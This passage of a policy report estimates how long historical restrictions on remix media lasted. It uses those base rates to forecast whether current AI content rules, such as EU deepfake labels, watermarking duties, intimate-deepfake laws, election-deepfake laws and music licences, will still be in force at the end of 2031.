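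Moral rules have the highest ending rate on both counts, but the evidence for a real difference is modest. If a rule's ground made no difference, a gap between moral and ownership rules at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. There is stronger evidence for a difference between the two kinds of ownership rule. Seven of the nine rules backed by law are still in force, compared with one of the seven that owners made for themselves, and such a gap would occur by chance about one time in fifty.

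### Explanations, and the cases against them

Ownership rules may be more likely to last when a few owners gain a lot from enforcing them, as with the song licence, sample clearance and Content ID, but such gains are neither sufficient nor necessary. Warner, EMI and Constantin Film, which blocked the *Downfall* parodies, were also single owners with a clear interest, and each gave up or changed course within months. Enforcement has to benefit the owner more than it harms them, and Warner was threatening its own customers. France's law on publications for the young has lasted even though nobody collects royalties from it.

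Payment looks like a more promising explanation for why some restrictions lasted. The 1909 licence, sample clearance and Content ID all let a maker pay, or give up advertising revenue, instead of stopping, and all three are still in force. Payment can also end a ban. The American Federation of Musicians forbade its members to make records in 1942, then wound down the ban in return for royalties, as Grady and Castro recount. Germany's restriction on sampling counts against this explanation, because it ended after eighteen and a half years even though producers could have bought licences throughout. Several bans have also lasted without any payment option, including the Air Pirates ruling and FanFiction.net's ban on adult stories.

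All three rules in the table that American officials enforced on moral or labelling grounds ended within four years, and First Amendment review by American courts explains this very well. Judges struck down the Los Angeles ordinance and reversed the 2 Live Crew ruling, and the senators who dropped the film label gave free speech as one of their reasons. Outside the United States, six of the eight rules that officials enforced are still in force. The exceptions are the Canadian and British comics laws, which prosecutors stopped using without a court order. Free-speech review has limited copyright much less. For example, the Air Pirates raised a free speech defence and lost.

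How easily a category can be judged matters less to a restriction's survival than one would expect. Film ratings have long outlived the colorization label, even though the label was much easier to apply. Vague wording did hurt the Los Angeles ordinance, but shopkeepers also had no ratings board to consult before risking a violation.

Restrictions that are easy to enforce have a better record of lasting. Examples include Content ID, the takedown system, and the Comics Code, which wholesalers enforced. However, LiveJournal's mass suspensions and Constantin's automatic blocking were just as easy to carry out and did not last. Easy enforcement lets a company offend many people before anyone inside it has reviewed a single case. France's commission has outlasted all of these systems, even though its work of reading new children's books is laborious.

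Only one rule in the table, the film label, had an expiry date, and it ended on that date. One case can't show much, and 17 of the 18 endings happened without an expiry date. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen describes a temporary law as one that terminates unless the legislature acts. Inaction usually protects a rule, but it ends a temporary one. Jones and Quandt (2025), in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, found that expiry dates matter only when lapse is a credible threat, and become symbolic where renewal is a habit. When Congress banned breaking encryption, it made the ban permanent and set expiry dates only for the exemptions, so film studios don't have to do anything to keep the ban.

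The arrival of a new generation of users can't explain most of the endings, because 11 of the 18 came within ten years, before one generation could have replaced another. It is the usual explanation for comics, and it fits the Comics Code, whose last members had grown up after the panic, and perhaps Lucasfilm. Eight rules have also lasted more than 30 years. Film ratings show why age alone doesn't remove a rule. The children they were meant to protect became parents, and many of them wanted ratings for their own children.

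The longest-lasting rules seem to be those that people apply as part of their ordinary jobs, which may also be what kept France's comics law going. Royalty departments, ratings boards and clearance firms have work to do whether or not the public is worried. This explanation was chosen after the outcomes were known, so it deserves less trust than one chosen beforehand, and it has exceptions. The first comics code had hired reviewers but collapsed in two years, while the Parental Advisory mark has lasted 41 years even though nobody checks how record companies use it.

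### Did earlier policymakers hold back?

Film censorship contradicts Grady and Castro's claim that policymakers did little to restrict earlier creative tools, and the table lists more counterexamples. Congress regulated piano rolls and phonograph records in 1909. It required labels on colorized films within a few years of the first ones, and banned breaking DVD encryption when DVDs were still new. American courts and record companies had restricted digital sampling by the early 1990s.

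Grady and Castro's own history of film also includes examples that are not in the table. In 1907, Denmark's justice minister instructed police chiefs about films that might corrupt the young. In 1921, officials in the Var, in southern France, issued an edict against films with criminal heroes.

The claim of past restraint has one good example. In 1930 the musicians' union asked the Federal Radio Commission to limit the playing of records on air, and failed. A weaker version of the claim would also hold, because lawmakers seldom banned the tool itself. They left the phonograph, the sampler and the colorizing computer legal, and decided who got paid or what an audience had to be told. Software for breaking encryption is an exception, as was the early printing press in England.

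The comics cases give some support to their advice to wait until a panic is over. Of the six comics rules from 1948 to 1955 in the table, four stopped operating within 15 years, and only the French law is still in force. Rules written during a panic may therefore be worse, though the Comics Code did a lot of damage before it ended.

### How long laws survive in general

Research on how long American laws survive is a useful check on a list of 39. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa reports in *Undoing Past Policies* that Congress is most likely to repeal a law within ten years of passing it, and that the probability then drops sharply. Part of his explanation is that a new bill can take many forms, so its sponsors can trade votes and add provisions until they have a majority, while a repeal offers only a choice between the current law and whatever came before. Groups that benefit from a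 law also organize to defend it. In a comparison of bills over 60 years, repeals were the least likely of five types to pass either chamber.

Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, counted 89 major repeals from 1877 to 2012, or 1.3 per Congress. This count doesn't show how likely a major law was to be repealed, because it doesn't include how many were in force. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), repeals cluster when a united party takes power after a long time in the minority, and tax laws and wartime laws are especially vulnerable. Few rules on remix media have belonged to one party, so a change of government seldom threatens them, though a rule that became a party cause would lose that protection.

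The closest comparable rate comes from a study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell of federal domestic programs created from 1971 to 2003. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that programs in the study had a four to five per cent chance each year of "mutating or dying" during their first decade.

Splitting the 39 restrictions at their tenth birthday gives a similar pattern:

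| Restrictions | First ten years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| All 39 | 11 endings in 299 rule-years, 3.7% a year | 7 in 561, 1.2% a year |
| The 20 public rules | 4 endings in 160 rule-years, 2.5% a year | 3 in 324, 0.9% a year |

The public rules are the fairer comparison with federal programs, and they ended less often. But Berry and his colleagues also counted programs that changed substantially, which the table leaves out. By their measure, the 1909 licence would have "mutated" several times.

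Ragusa attributes the falling risk to entrenchment, meaning that a law gains defenders as it ages. But the average risk could also fall because some rules are fragile from the start and disappear first, even if no single rule becomes safer. The restrictions here give some support to this second explanation. Four of the 11 that ended early did so within a year, and three of those four were owners' own policies, which had no statute or precedent behind them.

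Outright repeal is also uncommon. Ballotpedia's *How many times have state legislatures amended or repealed citizen initiatives?* covers 152 state laws that voters approved from 2010 to 2023. Legislators amended 24 and repealed key provisions of only five. Counting only repeals would miss nearly all of the seven public rules in the table that stopped applying. Courts ended three, prosecutors stopped enforcing two, and one expired. A legislature changed the seventh, Germany's sampling rule, but only after the EU's top court had rejected the old exception.

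*Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) studied amendments to significant laws and found that laws passed by diverse coalitions were less durable than those passed by strong, unified ones. The project's report on Grantome, a database of research grants, adds that laws passed under divided government are amended sooner. The two best American tests here, both passed under divided government, had opposite results. The film label, passed by a Democratic Congress under a Republican president, lasted three years, while Congress has largely left alone the takedown system, passed by a Republican Congress under a Democratic president, for 28 years.

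### Objections

The most serious objection is that famous panics are a biased sample. Patashnik argues that people think government programs last forever because they look at the survivors and overlook the ones that ended. In *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, Mayhew and Yan (2025) chose three American repeal campaigns, against Prohibition, a labour law and the Affordable Care Act, partly by how much newspapers had written about them. They acknowledge that the cases are extreme and ask readers to judge what conclusions the cases support.

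The remix media cases probably leave out small rules that a website or publisher dropped without telling anyone. Adding ten such rules, each lasting two years, would lower the share still in force from 54 to 43 per cent and raise the yearly ending rate from 2.1 to 3.2 per cent. The cases must also leave out dull rules that still apply but that nobody has written about, and adding those would have the opposite effect. Historians and journalists are probably more likely to record a dramatic failure than either kind of rule, so the size of the bias is unknown, but it would have to be large for the typical restriction to be short-lived.

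The cases are also mostly American. Public rules ended at about the same rate in the United States (four endings in 271 rule-years, or 1.5 per cent a year) as elsewhere (three in 213, or 1.4 per cent), but for different reasons. American courts remove moral rules quickly, while foreign prosecutors tend to let them lapse. Private rules are harder to compare because almost all of those in the table come from American companies or communities, or operated on American websites.

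Coding the outcomes involves judgement, and some judgements change the results. Bleeding Cool's *The Comics Code's Last Executive Director* (2011) said that the Code had not figured prominently in the business for some 20 years. Scoring the Code as dormant from 1991 would cut its life from 56 years to 37, but would raise the ending rate for industry rules only from 1.2 to 1.3 per cent.

The definition of a label matters much more. Film ratings, game ratings, the Parental Advisory mark and the two fan fiction systems all warn people about what a work contains, mostly to protect children, so they could just as well count as moral rules. Moving them to that group leaves only four labels, all of which describe how a picture was altered. Those four had one ending in 30 rule-years, or 3.3 per cent a year. The rate for moral rules falls to 2.5 per cent, and the apparent advantage of labels disappears.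 If officials in Israel and France never enforce their retouching labels, this kind of label has an even worse record.

The cases influenced one another. British members of parliament quoted Wertham, the comics publishers had Hollywood's code to copy, and the takedown law influenced YouTube's Content ID. Related rules tend to last or end together, so the 39 cases contain less information than 39 independent ones would. If they were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share still in force would run from about 38 to 69 per cent. If they are worth about 20 independent cases, it runs from 32 to 76 per cent. That leaves too much uncertainty to rank small groups, such as the five website rules and the seven industry ones. The difference between owners backed by a law and owners without one is large enough to take more seriously.

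## How long current AI content rules are likely to last

The probabilities in this section are this report's own estimates of the chance that each rule will still be in force at the end of 2031. An amended rule counts as still in force if the same people still have to do much the same thing.

### Europe's deepfake label, worked in full

The AI Act's duty to label deepfakes most resembles the four past labels on altered pictures: the American film label and the Israeli, French and Norwegian retouching notices. These labels all describe how a picture was made, so they are harder to check than film or game ratings.

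The four labels had one ending in 30 rule-years. The formula exp(−*ht*) turns that into an 85 per cent chance of lasting five more years, but it trusts a single guess at the ending rate, and one ending is thin support for any guess. It is safer to average over every possible rate, weighting each by how well it fits the record. With *k* endings in *T* rule-years, the chance of lasting *t* more years is then

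(*T* / (*T* + *t*))ᵏ⁺¹.

This is Laplace's rule applied to time, and it works even when nothing has ended. For the four labels, it gives (30/35)², or 73 per cent.

The first adjustment excludes the film label, the only ending counted, because it had an expiry date and Article 50 has none. That leaves no endings in 27 rule-years and raises the estimate to 84 per cent. But those 27 years assume that officials in Israel and France apply their labels, and nobody has shown that they do. If they have never done so, the record is two endings in Norway's four rule-years, and the formula gives 9 per cent. Giving that possibility a one-in-five chance lowers the estimate to 69 per cent.

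The estimate goes back up by ten points because the EU has given its label more support than Israel or France gave theirs. Fines can reach €15 million, and 266 organizations have signed the code of practice. Legislators could easily have weakened the duty in 2026, when they postponed the rules for high-risk AI, but they left the transparency rules largely alone, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *You talkin to me*. The EU also seldom repeals laws. Although the European Commission made simplification a priority in 2017, its plan for that year was to repeal only 16 laws, all of them obsolete, according to Bruegel's *Simplifying EU law*.

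The last adjustment is for a one-in-ten chance that AI changes so much by 2031 that the past is no guide, in which case the probability is 50 per cent. The adjusted estimate is 0.9 × 79 + 0.1 × 50, or about 75 per cent.

The ten points and the one in five are both judgements, and the second matters more. If it were an even chance that Israel and France never applied their labels, the final figure would be 56 per cent. The choice of reference class matters more still:

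| Reference class | Endings | Rule-years | Chance of lasting to the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered-picture labels, if Israel and France never applied theirs | 3 | 7 | 12% |
| American film label alone | 1 | 3 | 14% |
| Altered-picture labels | 1 | 30 | 73% |
| All 39 past restrictions, first ten years only | 11 | 299 | 82% |
| Rules that officials enforced outside the United States | 2 | 154 | 91% |
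| All nine labels, including ratings | 2 | 186 | 92% |
| Close American referendums | – | – | about 99% |

The last row comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, whose *How long do policy changes matter* summarizes his study of more than 800 state policies that voters have narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. Just under 80 per cent of those that barely passed were in place a century later, against just under 40 per cent of those that barely failed. He thinks policies persist because people stop thinking about them after the vote. He counts a policy as in place if some version of it is, so his results are better evidence about whether Article 50 will still be law in 2031 than about whether anyone will be applying it. It is about 95 per cent likely to still be law then. He also found that policies with more news coverage before the vote were less likely to last, and AI rules get plenty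 of coverage.

### The other rules

Machine-readable marks have different precedents, in American rules that made manufacturers build in features most users never notice. From 1992 digital audio recorders had to limit repeated copying. From 2000 new televisions needed the V-chip, which lets parents block programmes by rating, and video recorders had to respond to a copy-protection signal. A court struck down a fourth rule, the "broadcast flag" for digital television, in 2005, before it took effect. Only the V-chip rule still has any effect. Congress never repealed the two recorder rules, but manufacturers stopped making the machines. If the recorder rules are counted as ending in about 2005 and 2016, there were three endings in 55 rule-years, or 71 per cent.

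Image generators will still exist in 2031, and the AI Act doesn't prescribe one method of marking, so the rule can remain in force if the method changes. An inspector can also check compliance by generating a picture and looking for the mark. These reasons support an estimate of 80 per cent that the rule will still apply to images, audio and video in 2031.

The rules on marking AI-generated text are less certain to last. Some Claude users cancelled their subscriptions when Anthropic began watermarking its output. In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, Mike Masnick (2026) expects people to use the marks to accuse honest writers of cheating, because a mark doesn't show whether a model wrote an essay or lightly edited it. He also points out that the code of practice doesn't require marks on text that a model only corrected or translated. Anthropic marks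 such text anyway. Legislators could easily exempt text in the next round of simplification, so the estimated chance that the requirement to mark it will last is 60 per cent.

The federal crime of publishing intimate deepfakes is best compared with state laws against sharing intimate images, which also protect particular people from exposure. The top courts of five states have upheld such laws, which by Laplace's rule gives an 86 per cent chance that the next one tested will be upheld. The estimate for the federal crime is higher, at 93 per cent, because a court may not rule on it by 2031 and Congress would probably rewrite it if it were struck down. All three moral or labelling rules that American officials enforced ended early, which by the same method gives a new one a 20 per cent chance of lasting, but that comparison is misleading because those rules didn't protect particular people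 from exposure. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) found that the number of states with laws on sexual deepfakes rose from 32 to 45 in about six months.

The duty to remove such images within 48 hours is closer to the copyright takedown rules, which have stayed in force for 28 years and suggest an 85 per cent chance of lasting. The duty is easier to attack in court because it gives the poster no counter-notice, so 80 per cent seems right.

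#### Elections

Thirty-one states have election deepfake laws, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Four of them, Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas, ban deceptive deepfakes even when labeled. Most of the others allow them with a disclaimer.

After courts struck down California's and Hawaii's laws, a federal judge limited enforcement of Montana's. Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing it against Dan Bartel, a former legislator, and the political committee whose advertising he coordinates. The law still applies to everyone else in Montana. Bartel could show that he risked prosecution because the state's campaign regulator had acted on complaints during the primary. A law is harder to challenge when nobody uses it, so the election laws that last longest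 may be the ones that states rarely enforce.

The estimate for the four outright bans starts from the 20 per cent of American rules of this kind that lasted. The bans have lasted better than that so far, and Texas passed its ban in 2019. A typical ban has perhaps a 55 per cent chance of surviving in court and, if it does, a 65 per cent chance that anyone still applies it, so its overall chance of lasting is about 35 per cent.

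The "paid for by" notice on federal campaign advertisements is a better precedent for disclosure rules. It has been law since 1976, and the Supreme Court upheld it by eight votes to one in 2010. That 50-year record gives a 91 per cent chance of survival. The law firm Holtzman Vogel's *Don't California My Arizona* recommends Arizona's narrow disclosure law as a model. But courts can still strike down laws that require disclaimers, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) shows. Hawaii's law also punished recklessness about "changing the voting behavior of voters", which could describe most campaign advertising. An 85 per cent chance that disclosure rules survive the courts and a 75 per cent chance that they then stay in use give about a 65 per cent chance that they last.

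#### Payment and private bans

For payment, the closest past rules are the song licence, sample clearance and Content ID. None of them has ended in a combined 171 years of use, which gives an estimated 97 per cent chance of lasting. But the new licences between record companies and AI music services are contracts that have to be renewed, and Disney's deal with OpenAI lasted only months. The chance that at least two of the three major record companies will still be licensing music to AI generators at the end of 2031 is about 85 per cent.

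No survival rate applies to whether American law will require a licence for training a chatbot, because that rule doesn't exist yet. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Justice Department has backed OpenAI in its copyright fight with *The New York Times*. Even so, several appeals courts will probably rule by 2031, and trial judges have already split on the reasoning. Multiplying a 55 per cent chance that at least one appeals court demands a licence by a 70 per cent chance that neither the Supreme Court nor Congress undoes that ruling gives about a 40 per cent chance that the law will require one.

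The weakest private bans on AI work have already ended. None of the private AI rules in the earlier table ended after its first year, over 8.2 rule-years, which gives a ban more than a year old a 62 per cent chance of surviving. Past website rules survived at a higher rate, 81 per cent. But editing software increasingly has AI built in, which will make it hard for a magazine or shop to say what it has banned. These two considerations roughly cancel, leaving an estimate of 60 per cent. Most of the bans that end will probably become disclosure rules.

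| Rule | Past rate | Estimate for the end of 2031 | Sign to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU deepfake labels | 73% | 75% | A first fine. With none by the end of 2028, the estimate should drop to about 60% |
| EU marks on AI images, audio and video | 71% | 80% | A detector that works across companies |
| EU marks on AI text | 71% | 60% | A proposal to exempt text |
| US crime of publishing intimate deepfakes | 86% | 93% | First federal appeal ruling |
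| US 48-hour removal duty | 85% | 80% | First penalty, or first free speech ruling |
| State bans on election deepfakes | 20% | 35% | The Ninth Circuit's ruling on California's law |
| State disclosure rules for AI campaign ads | 91% | 65% | Whether California renews its 2019 law, due to expire on 1 January 2027 |
| AI music licences | 97% | 85% | Renewal of the Udio and Suno deals, or a published price |
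| US duty to license chatbot training | none | 40% | The Supreme Court taking a training case |
| Private bans more than a year old | 62% | 60% | Large magazines or shops accepting AI-assisted work |

By March 2026, California's appeal was far enough along for a law professor to file a brief supporting The Babylon Bee (Dorney 2026, *Brief of Professor Jordan Dorney as Amicus Curiae in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellees*). The Ninth Circuit's ruling would affect more than California, because the court's decisions also bind Oregon, which has an outright ban, as well as Montana and Arizona.

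### Whether AI is too different

Someone could accept these calculations and still reject the comparison with past media restrictions. AI can produce convincing nude images of real schoolgirls, which no horror comic did. One person with a generator can make more images in an afternoon than a ratings board could review in a month. AI developers copy nearly everything they can find, far more than the two seconds a hip-hop producer took from a record. Actors and musicians want these rules and, unlike fan writers, have unions. Legislatures also have to define a technology that will have changed several times before the first case reaches an appeal court. If these objections are right, the fate of the Comics Code doesn't help predict how long AI rules will last.

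AI rules that protect an identifiable victim are more likely to last. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose face a flour company had printed on thousands of posters without asking her. The next year the state made it an offence to use a living person's picture in advertising or trade without written consent. That law, which unlike the comics laws addressed harm to a particular person, is still in force after 123 years. Hawaii seems to have learned the same lesson. Months after losing its election law, it banned deepfakes in advertisements without the subject's consent, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026).

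Judges have been less receptive to the same argument in election cases. AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* says the judge agreed that digitally altered content raised a new question, but held that the rise of AI did not justify departing from established First Amendment principles.

Volume only partly distinguishes AI content from earlier remix media. YouTube's software handles billions of copyright claims a year, so a flood of copies doesn't defeat enforcement if there is an original to compare them with. A newly generated fake has no original, which weakens any rule that depends on somebody noticing a missing label. This is partly why the estimates for visible labels should be lower than those for marks. High volume can, however, encourage private bans. *Clarkesworld* adopted one because of a flood of machine-written stories.

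The scale of AI training is not an entirely new problem, because lawmakers have charged before for uses that nobody could count. Since 1965 Germany has put a levy on recording equipment to pay for private copying, and collecting societies divide the money by estimate. Radio stations buy blanket licences on similar lines. These arrangements don't cover owners who belong to no society. Millions of people wrote the web pages in the training data, and a system that pays record companies may well pay them nothing.

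The musicians' union failed to get records off the radio but won royalties with its 1942 recording ban, when its members could withhold their own work. Actors could also withhold their work in 2023, when a strike won them consent rights over digital copies in film and television contracts. These cases are a good reason to expect consent and payment rules to last, but they give no reason to expect watermark rules to last.

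The argument about changing tools is the hardest to answer. Two of the four machine rules above outlived the machines they governed, and the film label lasted three years, nearly two of which the Librarian of Congress spent settling what "materially altered" meant. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls AI "new, complex, and hard-to-define" and wants Congress to keep revisiting which rules belong to the states. Freitas-Groff suspects that technology may do more than politics to end policies. Rules stay relevant longer when they describe the result instead of the tool. The test in the federal intimate image law is whether a reasonable viewer could tell the fake from an authentic picture, which will make sense whatever software people use in 2031. The allowance for upheaval covers some of the remaining concern, but one in ten is a guess, and a reader who expects AI to transform the world within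 five years should use a larger number.

### Whether the alarms were mistaken

Other writers accept the comparison with the past but draw the opposite lesson. Techdirt's *Our Inability To Recognize That Remixing Art Is Transformative* argues that courts and the public should have accepted sampling decades ago, and that copyright's treatment of mostly Black hip-hop artists drew little concern outside their scene. Masnick thinks the EU wrote its marking rule to counter a threat that never really arrived. Reason's *What the Past Can Teach Us About Our AI Fears* describes how Congress wisely ignored calls in the 1910s to ban faked photographs. Slater and Sinnreich cite Jack Valenti, the film industry's lobbyist, who compared the video recorder to a tidal wave shortly before videotapes became a major source of income for the studios he represented.

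Valenti's prediction was as wrong as people say, but American law never banned the video recorder, because the Supreme Court ruled five to four in 1984 that viewers could record programmes at home. The musicians' union feared drum machines and synthesizers, and no legislature restricted those either. These cases show that alarms often come to nothing, but we can't use them to estimate how long a rule lasts once it is made.

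Slater and Sinnreich's oldest example supports the other side. Filippo de Strata, a fifteenth-century friar in Venice, complained that cheap books were flooding the market and ruining writers. (In their quotation, a bracketed word identifies the scribes as the cause, but he was criticizing the printers.) Readers and later authors gained enormously from printing, while scribes largely lost their trade. Thousands of cinema musicians lost their work in much the same way when sound film arrived. A market can grow while some people in it are ruined, and those are the people who ask for rules.

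Reason's history of photography leaves out New York's 1903 law. Masnick's claim that the threat never arrived is fair for political deepfakes so far, but it is hard to apply to nudification sites, which drew tens of millions of visits in a single month of 2026.

Even if these writers are right about every alarm, the estimates would barely change, because rules don't end when people discover that the reasons for them were bad. The Comics Code lasted 56 years, although Wertham had falsified his evidence. Weak evidence has shortened a rule's life mainly in American courts, as when Los Angeles County could not show a link between crime comics and delinquency. The low estimate for election bans already includes the risk of such a court ruling.

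### What other forecasters expect

Few published forecasts cover AI content rules specifically. Most are about whether federal law will override state AI laws. On Manifold, a play-money betting site, *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* resolved to No after the Senate dropped the ten-year ban on state AI laws. A later market, *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, stood at 38 per cent in November 2025 and 24 per cent in March 2026. With about four weeks left, Congress has not passed such a law. In a third market, *Will a federal moratorium on ~all state level AI regulation*, the chance of one being in place before 2030 stood at 34 per cent in December 2025. These markets had few traders, so their percentages are more like the results of a small opinion poll than market prices.

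The 34 per cent is still useful for rules that apply to AI companies, such as California's duty to mark generated images. If a moratorium had an even chance of covering such rules and a 70 per cent chance of still being in place at the end of 2031, the chance that they would be suspended then is about 12 per cent. That would lower an estimate of 80 per cent for California's law to 70 per cent. Deepfake bans are safer because the 2025 proposal gained exceptions for child safety, deepfakes and the right to control one's likeness.

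The proposals of 2026 were also narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, and GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) adds that it covers state laws on AI development. Even if the bill passes in 2027, it would lapse by 2030 unless Congress extended it, and the state laws would revive before the end of 2031. Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (2026) reports a White House offer made in June. Congress would override state AI laws in exchange for a set of federal ones, including the NO FAKES Act on digital copies of people's voices and faces. People who make deepfakes would then face one federal rule instead of many state ones.

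Legal commentators mostly expect the states to keep their laws for now. State of AI's *Federal vs state AI regulation* calls President Trump's December 2025 order "preemption by lawsuit, not by decree" and predicts a constitutional clash. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the midterm elections, which gave Democrats both chambers from January, will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. House Democrats had already told Axios they would push a bill on election deepfakes. State laws on the subject have had support from both parties wherever they passed, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*, so a change of majority threatens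 them less than it does most AI legislation.

A forecast of "repeal" can mislead when it counts the loss of a single provision. In 2010 Ragusa used his data on landmark laws to predict the fate of the new health care act. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* he put the chance of some repeal, defined this way, in the next Congress at 52 to 59 per cent, depending on the midterms. In April 2011 Congress did repeal a provision he had named as a candidate, a tax-reporting rule for businesses, but the act itself is still law. The AI Act is likely to lose or change provisions in the same way, as it already has. In his data the risk of repeal peaks at about ten years, so laws passed between 2024 and 2026 are most at risk in the mid-2030s, beyond the period these estimates cover.
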